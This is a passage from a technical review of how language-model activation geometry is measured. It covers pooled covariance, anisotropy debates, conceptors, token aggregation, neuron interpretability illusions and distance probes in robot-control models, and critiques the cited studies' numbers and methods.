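The problem may not show up in held-out accuracy. With variance 1 in every direction, a classifier with its threshold at the midpoint of δ effectively sorts examples by domain. It classifies 80% of new examples correctly when the mix is the same, close to the 84% that the true concept direction achieves within a domain. Its accuracy is near 50% within either domain, and its overall accuracy would fall to 20% if the mix were reversed.

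The pooled covariance also allows a partial correction. Within each group, the mixture of domains adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16 to the variance along the domain axis, making it 17. Linear discriminant analysis divides by this variance and gives the direction (2, 6/17), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the concept. The correction works because both groups contain examples from each domain. If all the positives came from one domain and all the negatives from the other, the groups would have no extra variance along the domain axis, and the direction would be (2, 10).

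*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) found that tense can separate BERT's vectors for occurrences of the same verb more than meaning does. Occurrences with the same meaning but different tenses were on average 14.87 apart, compared with 14.24 for occurrences with different meanings in the same tense. If one sense of a verb appears mostly in the past tense, the difference of means between its senses will partly measure tense.

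### The anisotropy debate

Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether language models spread their activations evenly in all directions (isotropy) or unevenly (anisotropy). Much of the disagreement is about the effect of measuring many clusters as a single cloud.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, examined BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo and found no isotropic layer in any of them. The vectors occupied a narrow cone. Ethayarajh also found that two random words in GPT-2's last layer have an almost perfect cosine similarity on average. This seemed hard to reconcile with how well the models worked.

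The average cosine between vectors mainly measures how far their mean is from the origin. If all vectors have length one, the average cosine between two random ones is the squared length of their mean, regardless of how the vectors are spread around it. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, identified isolated clusters in the embedding space. After subtracting each cluster's own mean, they found cosines near zero, which they took as evidence of local isotropy.

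*Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan, 2026) reports the same pattern for whole texts. The researchers used two models, SBERT and DeBERTa, to embed 2,168 invoices from seven clients of a British accountancy firm. The average cosine between two invoices was 0.28 in SBERT and 0.93 in DeBERTa (averaging over tokens). When they subtracted the mean of each accounting category, the average cosine within categories fell to 0.003 in SBERT and 0.013 in DeBERTa.

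These near-zero cosines are weak evidence of isotropy, because subtracting a group's mean almost guarantees them. As with centred concept vectors, if the n centred vectors in a group have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/(n − 1), even when they all lie on one line. SBERT's clusters held about 37 invoices on average, which gives roughly −0.03, and the measured values were −0.015 and −0.031 for two ways of formatting the invoices. Random groups would also give values near zero, so the drop doesn't confirm Ceccherini and colleagues' suggestion that accounting categories cause the anisotropy.

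DeBERTa's activations are probably far from spherical even within clusters. Seven of the 768 dimensions account for 80% of the variance. K-means produced only two clusters, and by the formula for pooled covariance, the gap between two means adds variance in only one direction, so the rest of the concentration must come from within the clusters.

Rajaee and Pilehvar had already warned that cosines can miss this. They showed that GPT-2's vectors, after centring by cluster, lie close to a line and still have near-zero average cosines. Their own measure uses

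F(u) = Σ exp(u · wᵢ),

where the wᵢ are the activation vectors and u is a direction of length one. The score is the smallest value of F divided by the largest, over the principal directions, and is 1 for perfect isotropy. The table shows it before centring and after centring one, nine or twenty k-means clusters. RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT.

| Model | No centring | 1 cluster | 9 clusters | 20 clusters |
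|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.00005 | 0.010 | 0.131 | 0.262 |
| RoBERTa | 0.000003 | 0.015 | 0.545 | 0.603 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻¹⁷³ | 10⁻²²⁰ | 10⁻⁴¹ | 10⁻⁴⁶ |

They conclude that BERT and RoBERTa are almost isotropic within clusters and that GPT-2 isn't. But this score depends on the size of the vectors as well as their shape. For a centred, bell-shaped cloud, it is roughly exp(−(σ²_max − σ²_min)/2), where σ²_max and σ²_min are the largest and smallest variances. Halving every vector raises the score to its fourth root, which would take BERT from 0.010 to 0.32 with no change in shape. Clustering shortens the centred vectors, so some of the improvement comes simply from their smaller size.

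*IsoScore* (2021) proposes a measure that avoids both problems. The measure compares the list of variances along the principal axes with a list of equal variances. The squared cosine between the two lists is the effective dimension divided by d, so the score is essentially that fraction. Subtracting an overall mean doesn't change the score. Every contextual model tested scored below 0.18, though a low score doesn't imply that the vectors form a narrow cone.

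A low IsoScore on pooled data doesn't rule out round clusters either. The two clusters at ±5 would each score 1 alone and about 0.2 together. Because the origin is halfway between them, their average cosine would be near zero, so the two measures would also lead to opposite conclusions about whether the pooled data is isotropic.

### Whether clusters rule out isotropy

Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that strict isotropy and clusters are incompatible. A high silhouette score requires large distances between clusters and small distances within them, but they say isotropy requires all distances to be large. Both requirements can be met only if no two points have the same label. They extend the argument to linear classifiers, whose training objective pulls examples of a class together.

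To test this, they adjusted text and word embeddings directly to improve a linear classifier on four tasks. As training went on, silhouette scores rose and IsoScore fell. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.81 for sentiment to −0.98 for broad categories of word meaning.

The general claim is too strong, because the same data can have both a high IsoScore and a high silhouette. Three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle have equal variance in every direction of the plane, so their IsoScore is 1 and their silhouette is near 1. The same is true in d dimensions of d + 1 tight clusters at the corners of a regular simplex. The argument equates isotropy with large distances, but IsoScore ignores overall scale and depends only on how evenly the variance is spread.

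The formula for pooled covariance shows when the conflict occurs. The means of K clusters add variance in at most K − 1 directions, so if the clusters are tight and K is much smaller than d, the effective dimension can't be much above K − 1. This limit applies to Mickus and Attieh's sentiment test, which had two classes in 384 dimensions, but it doesn't necessarily apply to a model with tens of thousands of token types in 768 dimensions. They note that they didn't test held-out data or networks with non-linear layers.

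Anisotropy alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a model separates concepts. Knowing which clusters produce it is more useful. In SBERT, the invoice clusters matched vendors closely (normalized mutual information above 0.8) and accounting categories less closely (0.5 to 0.6). Each category is largely a pool of vendors. A rule that assigned each vendor its most common category beat linear classifiers trained on the unmodified embeddings, but it did badly on new clients, whose vendors were often missing from the training data.

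### Conceptors

*The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) tests how pooling affects a concept's measured geometry. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) study opposites, such as positive and negative sentiment, which they call the poles of a concept. They describe each concept with a conceptor, a type of filter that Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2014.

A conceptor is a matrix C that tries to reproduce a set of activations while staying small. If R is the covariance of the activations, the best such matrix is

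C = R(R + λI)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the penalty on size. Along a principal direction with variance r, the filter multiplies the activation by r/(r + λ), its gain. With λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its length and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. Unlike a difference of means, a conceptor can retain many directions, including ones along which both poles vary because of topic or wording.

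Fitting a conceptor to both poles at once uses the pooled covariance. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues prove that the result splits exactly into three parts:

C_pool = C̄ + D + J.

- C̄ is the weighted average of two conceptors, each fitted to one pole around its own mean.
- D comes from the gap between the means. It adds a single direction, (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ, where Σ_W is the average covariance within the poles. This resembles the direction from linear discriminant analysis, which reduced the effect of the domain in the example above.
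- J comes from differences in the shape of the two clouds. It is zero only if their covariances are equal.

For the two round clusters at ±5, with λ = 1, each pole's own filter has a gain of 0.5 in every direction. The pooled filter has a gain of 26/27, or 0.96, along the axis between them. The extra 0.46 comes entirely from D, since J is zero when the clusters have the same shape. If two poles instead have the same mean but variances of 1 and 9 along some direction, their own gains are 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7. The pooled variance is 5, which gives a gain of 0.83, and the extra 0.13 comes from J.

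### The advantage of pooled fits and the choice of centre

The main test used five models with two to nine billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The data were 1,400 reviews from three websites, 994 tweets for or against one of five topics, and 196 sentences about fourteen aspects of depression, such as sleep and appetite. The researchers left out one website, topic or aspect at a time, fitted conceptors to the rest and took the conceptors' 20 leading directions. Coverage is the share of the left-out group's squared difference of means that lies within those directions.

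They compared fits to both poles with fits to one pole, using the same number of sentences. The table gives coverage in per cent for some of the fifteen combinations of model and concept.

| Model and concept | Positive only, own centre | Positive only, shared centre | Negative only, own centre | Negative only, shared centre | Pooled, own centre | Pooled, shared centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
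| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 52.3 | 78.1 | 48.4 | 80.2 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, political stance | 49.8 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, depression | 74.2 | 82.6 | 74.4 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, sentiment | 94.0 | 96.5 | 93.8 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, sentiment | 21.8 | 48.3 | 11.4 | 49.6 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

When each fit subtracted its own mean, the pooled fit beat the positive-only fit in all fifteen cases and the negative-only fit in fourteen. When all fits subtracted the same centre, the pooled fit beat the positive-only fit in only four cases and the negative-only fit in only six.

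The pooled-covariance formula explains most of this reversal. A positive-only fit around its own mean uses Σ₊, which contains no information about where the negative pole is. Centring the fit on the midpoint between the poles puts the positive mean at δ/2, so the fit uses Σ₊ + δδᵀ/4. Pooling two equal groups adds the same term. Most of the advantage of pooled fits therefore comes from information about the gap between the means, which a fit to one pole also captures if it is centred on the midpoint.

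In a second test, the researchers removed D, J or both from the pooled filter and measured how well each version reproduced the left-out difference. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, the error was 0.249 with C̄ alone, 0.147 with D added, 0.168 with J added and 0.098 with both. The full filter had the lowest error in every comparison, across three values of λ and two layers. But adding D or J can only increase the filter's gains, and a filter that left everything unchanged would have no error. When the researchers scaled the filters to the same total gain, the full filter had the lower error in 137 of 270 comparisons. When they used only the 20 leading directions, all at full strength, it had the lower error in 251 of 270. Pooling therefore helped to find directions that carry over to new groups, but the full filter's lower error before these adjustments seems to come largely from its higher gains.

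Unlike with the other concepts, adding D to C̄ for political stance barely reduced the error in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.209 to 0.207. The five topics were abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton, and being in favour of one has no fixed relation to being in favour of another. Pooling them probably cancels much of the difference between "for" and "against", as with the subtypes at +3 and −3. A classifier trained on D's direction and tested on the left-out topic had 58% balanced accuracy, compared with 95% for sentiment and 98% for depression.

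The 20 pooled directions gave better coverage, but a classifier using only D's direction beat one using all 20 in 25 of 30 comparisons and tied in two. The extra directions preserve more of each sentence, but classification requires only the information that distinguishes the poles.

### The comparison group is a pool too

"Not depressed" can mean several things. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues matched sentences such as "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal" with sentences that described ordinary functioning, explicitly denied the symptom, or expressed enthusiasm about the hobbies. They estimated the difference in mean activations for some symptoms, then measured how much of the difference for other symptoms lay in the same direction.

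In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 23% with enthusiasm as the comparison, 35% with ordinary functioning and 80% with explicit denial. The corresponding cosines are 0.48, 0.59 and 0.90. Denials may transfer so well because they share a grammatical form, such as "have not lost", regardless of the symptom. If a study pooled all three kinds of comparison, the resulting direction would depend on how many of each it included.

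### Subspace overlap

A conceptor retains several directions, so comparing two concepts requires more than one cosine. If the columns of U_A and U_B are k leading directions for each concept, at right angles within each set, the overlap is

(1/k) ‖U_Aᵀ U_B‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, in this case all the squared cosines between the two sets. The overlap is 0 if every direction of one concept is orthogonal to every direction of the other and 1 if both sets span the same subspace. With k = 1 it is the squared cosine, so the toy sentiment and politeness directions, with a cosine of 0.64, have an overlap of 0.41. Overlap is also exactly the share of squared length that the second concept's directions lose, on average, if one removes the first concept's subspace from the activations.

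For each concept, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used 100 pairs of short sentences with opposite meanings and the 20 leading directions at every layer. The table gives averages over layers.

| Model | Sentiment and depression | Sentiment and politics | Depression and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.321 | 0.154 | 0.163 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.332 | 0.169 | 0.182 |
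| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.318 | 0.096 | 0.108 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.221 | 0.035 | 0.042 |

Sentiment and depression overlapped more than any other pair of concepts at all 168 combinations of model and layer. Removing the directions for one would leave 67–78% of the squared length of the other's directions, while removing the political directions would leave 82–96%.

Two random 20-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of 20/d, which is about 0.01 for these models, so all the values are above chance. It is less clear how much of the excess is due to the concepts, because the 20 directions come from pooled fits and also include variation in topic and wording. Typical sentences were "I feel great today" for sentiment, "Nothing interests me" for depression and "I support student debt relief" for politics. The sentiment and depression sentences describe personal feelings, while the politics sentences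 describe policy, so the ranking could partly reflect that difference. The overlap between neutral sentences on the same subjects would be a better baseline than random subspaces.

### Amplifying and generating text

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also tried to strengthen whatever sentiment, political view or mood a text already expressed. They changed an activation h to

h + tC(h − c),

where c is the midpoint of the fitted groups and t sets the strength, and scored the result with a fixed linear classifier. Conceptors fitted to both poles made positive examples more positive and negative ones more negative in all 30 conditions on average. Conceptors fitted to the positive pole and a neutral reference did so in 7.

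One variant hid the opposite subtypes by pooling positive and negative examples as "present", without pole labels, and contrasting them with the neutral reference. Amplifying along the difference between the means of these two groups did not strengthen both poles in any of the 30 conditions. In 119 of 120 fits, both pole means fell on the same side of the midpoint, so amplification moved them in the same direction.

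The extra directions of the pooled conceptor mattered less than the labels did. Amplifying along the single line between the two poles also worked in all 30 conditions on average, although it was less reliable in individual tests, strengthening both poles in 38 of 60, compared with 56 for the conceptor. The pooled-covariance formula helps predict which does better. The share of variance along that line that comes from the gap between the means is

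(‖δ‖²/4) / (‖δ‖²/4 + variance within the poles).

When this share was at least half, amplifying along the line did better in all 25 tests. When it was below half, the conceptor did better in 26 of 35 tests.

To test whether filtering affects what models write, the researchers steered them during generation on 596 new inputs per model. A language model, GPT-6-Luna, judged whether each response expressed the intended pole more strongly than an unsteered one. The full conceptor won 47% of comparisons, a single-direction version won 50%, adding the difference of means won 13%, and amplifying along the line between the means won 12%. Asking for stronger expression in the prompt won 74%.

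The single-direction result means the advantage over mean-based methods didn't depend on keeping many directions. Ties also counted as failures, so a method that barely changed the text would score low even if it did no harm. The share of comparisons each method lost outright would show how much of the gap comes from ties.

### Balanced sampling

The most direct way to keep a domain out of the difference of means is to draw the same proportion of positive and negative examples from it. The domains don't have to be equally common. In the domain example, if 80% of the positive examples and 80% of the negative examples came from the shifted domain, δ would be (2, 0).

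If the data are already fixed, weighting can do the same. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues give each website or topic equal weight, and each pole equal weight within it, so Amazon's 200 reviews count as much as Yelp's 600. This adds noise when a group is small, as with their climate change topic, which has only 48 tweets, 24 on each side.

When both domains are equally common in each group, the domain no longer affects the difference of means, but it still adds 25 units to each group's variance along the domain axis. In a two-dimensional version of the example, the distance between the means divided by the typical spread would be 0.38, compared with 1.41 within a single domain.

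### Centring by group

Subtracting each domain's own mean removes this extra spread. Gupta and colleagues similarly subtracted each excerpt's average from its weekday activations.

If the positive and negative examples are unbalanced within a domain, the ordinary domain mean contains some of the concept. In the 80:20 example, with equally many positives and negatives overall, subtracting that mean would shrink the concept's shift from 2 to 1.28. Subtracting the midpoint of the domain's positive and negative means is better because it preserves the full shift.

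Researchers should centre by the groups they want to ignore, not the groups they want to compare. For example, subtracting each accounting category's mean from its invoices removes the differences in position that separate the categories. Centring by k-means clusters carries a similar risk, because some clusters may correspond to the concept being measured. Centring also corrects only for differences in position, so if a concept has a different direction in each domain, the directions still differ afterwards.

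### Reporting each subtype

To reveal subtypes at +3 and −3, one has to measure each subtype against the rival separately and report the individual results, including the worst, because neither balancing nor centring by domain reveals them. The cosine between the subtypes' directions also shows how they are related. It is −1 in this example, near 1 if the subtypes share a direction, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

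Estimating each subtype separately leaves fewer examples for each estimate, so the distances and cosines between estimates need a small-sample correction before they can show that two subtypes differ. Leaving out one subtype at a time, as in the coverage tests, is a useful compromise. It keeps most of the data for fitting and still shows which subtypes the result fails to transfer to.

If nobody has labelled the subtypes, clustering the concept's examples may suggest some. Someone still has to read the texts, because the clusters may instead reflect vendor, tense or sentence length.

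### When pooling is right

Pooling is better when the subtypes share a direction and have similar covariances, because the extra examples then reduce noise without changing what is measured. They help most with covariance matrices, which take far more data to estimate than means do.

Pooling is also appropriate when the question is about the mixture itself. For example, a monitor's error rate on a known mix of traffic is an average over that mix, and the effective dimension of a whole corpus should reflect the distances between its topics. Such a result holds only for that mix, so the report should include each group's share of it.

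Measuring the axis between two opposites requires examples of both, and here too it makes sense to combine them in one fit. But the fit should keep the term pq δδᵀ and record each example's pole. Combining the poles under a single label such as "has sentiment" works for detecting strong feeling of either kind, but the difference from neutral text will then carry little information about whether the feeling is positive or negative.

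## What averaging over tokens and contexts does to the measurements

A text of 100 tokens produces 100 activation vectors at each layer, and most researchers replace them with a single vector before measuring anything. Ponde and colleagues averaged over the tokens of each tweet, and Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over tokens and then over hundreds of stories. This step, called aggregation, can make two concepts look much better or much worse separated than they are in the individual activations.

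### A signal on 5% of the tokens

Suppose a linear probe reads a concept from every token. In ordinary texts the readings scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Texts that contain the concept have the same scatter, but 5 of their 100 tokens read 6 higher. (Each reading is a dot product, so averaging the readings gives the same number as reading the averaged activation.)

The average reading of a concept text is higher than that of an ordinary text by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. How easily this difference can be detected depends on how much the averages of ordinary texts vary. If the noise on different tokens is independent, an average over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. The two kinds of text are then 3 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them classifies 93% of texts correctly.

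The tokens of a real text share a topic, an author and a style, so their noise is usually correlated. If every pair of tokens has correlation ρ, the average over n tokens has variance

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For ρ = 0.2 and n = 100, the variance is 0.208 and the standard deviation is 0.46. The separation drops from 3 to 0.66 and the accuracy to 63%. A hundred tokens correlated at 0.2 reduce the noise only as much as about five independent tokens would. Longer texts hardly help, because the variance can't fall below ρ.

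The separation of 3 between averaged texts can also mislead. With independent noise, the average for a concept text is higher than the average for an ordinary text 98% of the time, but a random token from a concept text has a higher reading than a random token from an ordinary text only 52.5% of the time. A large separation between averages is therefore weak evidence of how well the model distinguishes the texts at any one token. The separation also grows with the square root of text length when the share of signal tokens stays the same, so a difference in separation between essays and tweets is partly due to their lengths.

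One can also summarize each text by its highest reading instead of its average. With independent noise, the highest of 100 readings is typically about 2.5 in an ordinary text and 7.2 in a concept text. A threshold of 4.5 misclassifies about one ordinary text in 3,000 and almost no concept texts. The table gives the separation for both summaries, measured as the difference between the two kinds of text divided by their typical spread. "Correlated" means ρ = 0.2 throughout.

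| Signal | Average, independent | Average, correlated | Highest token, independent | Highest token, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on 5 of 100 tokens | 3.0 | 0.66 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| 6 on 5 of 1,000 tokens | 0.95 | 0.07 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 on all 100 tokens | 3.0 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The top and bottom rows have identical averages, so you can't tell from the averages alone whether a signal is strong on a few tokens or weak on all of them. Using the highest token value works very well for the concentrated signal and badly for the spread-out one. The middle row has the same five signal tokens in a text ten times as long, which dilutes the signal in the average but barely affects the highest value.

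These figures assume bell-shaped noise, which makes the highest token's reading look more reliable than it is. If one token in 1,000 had a reading above the threshold for reasons unrelated to the concept, about 10% of ordinary 100-token texts would contain such a token, and 63% of 1,000-token texts would.

### The high tail in real models

Real concept signals are often concentrated in this way. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, used datasets whose labels mark the image patches or words that belong to each concept. They scored every token by its dot product with a concept vector, then compared tokens inside the concept with tokens from inputs that lack it altogether. (They excluded the remaining tokens of an input that has the concept, because attention may have copied the concept to them.)

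In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, on photographs with labelled surfaces, the scores of tokens inside a concept and tokens outside it overlapped almost completely in the early layers. They separated in later layers, but mostly at the highest scores. At best, about 40% of the tokens inside a concept scored above the 98th percentile of the tokens outside it, so most still scored within the usual range for tokens outside the concept. On text, the share above that threshold was generally lower.

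Most photographs that contained a concept had at least one token above the 98th percentile. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a set of 100 independent tokens without the concept will have at least one above the 98th percentile 87% of the time.

A better test is whether the highest token can detect the concept in new inputs. The table shows F1 scores for the same model. The "summary token" is a special token that represents the whole input. "Prompt" means asking the model whether the concept is present. COCO, OpenSurfaces and Pascal contain photographs, PERSUADE contains student essays, El Capitan contains software reviews, and GoEmotions contains short comments labelled for emotion.

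| Dataset | Random token | Last token | Average | Summary token | Prompt | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

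Using the highest-scoring token beats averaging over tokens on all six datasets, by 6 to 18 points. These datasets favor the highest-scoring token because an object in a photograph or a claim in an essay usually occupies only part of the input. A probe trained on averaged activations would be a useful comparison, because it could put less weight on directions in which whole texts differ.

Goldberg and colleagues also varied the threshold. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of the tokens inside the concept exceeded it, and they conclude that the reliable evidence is confined to this small tail. But they still counted a concept as detected if a single token exceeded the threshold. This rule requires a high threshold whatever the other tokens contain, because almost every input has some token above a low one. In the bottom row of the example, every token carries a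 little evidence that this rule misses but averaging can pick up. The results show that the rule depends on the tail, but not that the remaining tokens are uninformative.

For sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, performance was about the same at every threshold. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that SAE training already removes most weak activations.

### How attention could produce the tail

Goldberg and colleagues explain the tail with a simplified attention head, one of the units in a transformer that move information between tokens. The head looks for the concept and writes what it finds back along the same direction. If sᵢ is the concept reading of token i, the head changes it to

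sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where the weights αᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ) and add up to 1 for each i. A token with a high reading thus gives more weight to other tokens with high readings, and its own reading rises more.

In an example with ten tokens and λ = γ = 0.5, eight tokens read 0, one reads 1 and one reads 2. Each token at 0 weights all ten equally and moves to 0.15. The token at 1 moves to 1.29 and the token at 2 to 2.48. The gap between the lower two values grows by 14% and the gap between the upper two by 20%. Goldberg and colleagues prove that, in general, the upper gap grows more when the readings, weighted by attention, have a longer tail on the high side. If the head acts many times, nearly all the weight goes to the most extreme tokens. Every high token then receives nearly the same update, and the relative differences among the high tokens disappear.

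They found heads that match this description for every concept in each model, with a median of six per concept. In 80 of 83 cases, removing these heads narrowed the gap between the highest and typical readings more than removing random heads did. This supports the account, but they had selected heads that write along the concept direction, so one would expect removing them to affect concept readings more than removing random heads. The theory also starts from readings that are already lopsided and doesn't explain why they are.

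### One neuron with several meanings

Aggregating over contexts has caused problems for longer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried to work out what single neurons in BERT's last layer represent by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

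Neurons in the study had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, so anyone who looked at only one dataset would have reached a clear but wrong conclusion about what a neuron represents. Random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% for randomly drawn sentences.

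The datasets occupied different regions of activation space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart. The top sentences along a given direction therefore came from the edge of a different region in each dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that sentences in the same neighbourhood tend to resemble one another, so ten sentences from one edge share a theme even if the direction itself has no meaning. Their measure of this, on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher for neurons with a visible pattern (0.026) than for the others (0.010). Both values are low, so they support the explanation only weakly.

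They distinguish three kinds of concept. A *global* concept has a direction along which it becomes more common, starting from anywhere in the space. A *dataset-level* concept has such a direction only within the region that one dataset occupies. A *local* concept forms a cluster and has no such direction.

To look for global concepts in BERT, researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words occurred in each fifth. Within one dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the fifths for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, but only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets. Chance would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset, but practically never the same trend in all four. BERT thus seems to have some global directions, but most directions that look meaningful in one dataset don't keep that meaning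 in the others.

Merging the datasets before picking the top sentences wouldn't have solved the problem, because most of the sentences would have come from whichever dataset extended furthest along the direction, hiding the other meanings.

### One word in many contexts

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how context changes a concept's activations. They took 40 words, from abstract ones such as "belief" and "hope" to concrete ones such as "folder" and "carpet", and found 100 Wikipedia passages for each. They treated each word's activations in its 100 passages as a cloud and compared these clouds across 23 language models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

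For each word, they made a table of the similarities between its activations in every pair of passages. They then compared the tables from two models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is 1 when the tables match except for scale and near 0 when they are unrelated. For most pairs of models, the score stayed above 0.7 at matching depths, with a modest drop near the final layers. This means that contexts that give a word similar activations in one model largely do so in the other. The score doesn't measure how much the activations of different words overlap.

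Since each word had its own passages, this experiment couldn't show how the same context affects different words. For that, Hu and colleagues put about 1,000 words into the same six templates. The neutral one was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. The others asked for the word's category, sensory properties, typical situation, associated feelings or general knowledge. If r(w, τ) is the activation of word w in template τ, and τ₀ is the neutral template, the displacement is

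φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀).

Hu and colleagues found that a template displaced each word in its own direction and by its own amount. They conclude that no single direction dominates, because the leading principal component explained only 7–15% of the variance in the directions and the typical angle between a displacement and the average direction was about 38 to 50 degrees. Subtracting the average displacement would therefore not fully remove the template's effect, whereas subtracting an excerpt's average removed most of the scatter from the weekday clusters.

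That conclusion understates how much the words have in common. Principal components describe variation around the average displacement, so the 7–15% excludes that average. Unrelated displacements in thousands of dimensions would be almost at right angles to their average. Here the angles are 38 to 50 degrees, so the average direction accounts for roughly 40–60% of a displacement's squared length. A single vector per template therefore captures about half of what the template does to a word. Some of that half may just reflect the template's wording, which is the same for every word.

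### What the average leaves out

The discarded part varies with properties of the word, so it is not random. The table gives the ranges of the rank correlations that Hu and colleagues report across four of the models at three depths. Displacement length is relative to the length of the word's neutral activation, and concreteness comes from human ratings.

| Property of the word | Displacement length | Angle from the average direction |
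|---|---|---|
| Lexical density | −0.32 to −0.22 | −0.23 to −0.10 |
| Concreteness | −0.13 to 0.22 | −0.41 to −0.21 |

Words with high lexical density moved less, and concrete words moved in more typical directions. These correlations are modest. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation in the rankings.

"Density" here means a word's average cosine similarity to other words in word2vec, not packing density or point density. It reflects usage in news text rather than the activations of the models under study, so the correlation doesn't show that words in crowded parts of activation space move less. Calculating density from each model's own activations in the neutral template could test this. The length measure also needs checking, because a word with a long neutral activation gets a low value even if the template moves it as far as any other word.

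Hu and colleagues interpret the concreteness result as a sign that abstract words move in more variable directions across contexts. But the angle compares a word with the other words in the same template, so an abstract word could have a large angle in every template and still move in much the same direction each time. Comparing each word's five displacements with one another would test the interpretation directly.

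The discarded part can be predicted, which is better evidence that it has structure. Hu and colleagues recorded displacements for 80% of the words in one model and predicted those of the remaining 20% as weighted averages of the recorded ones. They based the weights on how similar the words' displacements were in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions for Llama, Ministral and Gemma models pointed towards the true displacements even after the average was subtracted, while shuffled weights gave results near zero. If the displacements were specific to each word but random, their similarities in Qwen2.5-7B would not have helped predict them in the other models.

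Averaging over contexts can also change the apparent relation between two concepts. Suppose one word has the activation (1, 1) in legal texts and (1, −1) in recipes, and another word has the reverse. The two words are at right angles in both kinds of text. But if both kinds are weighted equally, each word's average is (1, 0), so the averaged vectors have a cosine of 1. The cosine between averaged vectors applies to a particular mixture of contexts, and may differ from the cosine in every one of them.

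### Near and far in robot-control models

A single measurement can miss a code that depends on context, as a robotics example shows. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The main one, MolmoBot, controls a simulated arm that picks up objects. The researchers moved the target object to new places in 905 scenes, recorded the activations, and trained linear probes on them to predict the distance between the gripper and the object.

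One probe covered distances below 15 cm, and another covered 15 to 70 cm. To test whether they relied on the same directions, the researchers removed the far probe's direction from all activations, trained a new far probe on what was left, and repeated this up to 32 times. Afterward, R², the share of variance that a probe predicts, had dropped from 0.84 to near zero in the far range but was still 0.71 in the near range. Removing near directions had the opposite effect.

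The researchers also trained two probes on the whole dataset. For one, they raised every distance below 15 cm to 15 cm, and for the other, they lowered every distance above 15 cm to 15 cm, so that each probe had to track only one range. The two probe directions had a cosine of 0.04. Estimation noise explains part of why the cosine is so low, because even two copies of the same probe, trained on separate halves of the scenes, had a cosine of only about 0.23. Dividing 0.04 by 0.23 suggests a true cosine of about 0.17, or an angle of roughly 80 degrees. The researchers also built artificial activations that encode distance along one direction. The same procedure gave a cosine of 0.95 on these, so it doesn't produce right angles by itself.

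A single probe for the full range did worse than the pair, and its overall score could easily hide the problem. About 17% of the states were in the near range. Suppose distances are spread evenly within each range, and a probe reads far distances perfectly but returns 7.5 cm for everything below 15 cm. The unexplained variance is 0.17 × 15²/12, or about 3 cm². The total variance is about 385 cm², mostly because the far range is wide and its mean is 35 cm from the near one. The probe would have an R² of 0.99 but couldn't distinguish distances within the last 15 cm, where the gripper needs precision most.

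The researchers ruled out the simpler explanations that the near direction only tracks position or contact. It hardly overlapped with the directions for the position of the gripper or the object, and it worked equally well when nothing was touching the object except the surface under it. They suggest that the network separates the scales because one direction with limited numerical precision can't represent both, but this remains a hypothesis. The same pattern appeared in two other models on recordings of real robots, where the distance to the eventual grasp point was used in place of the distance to the object.

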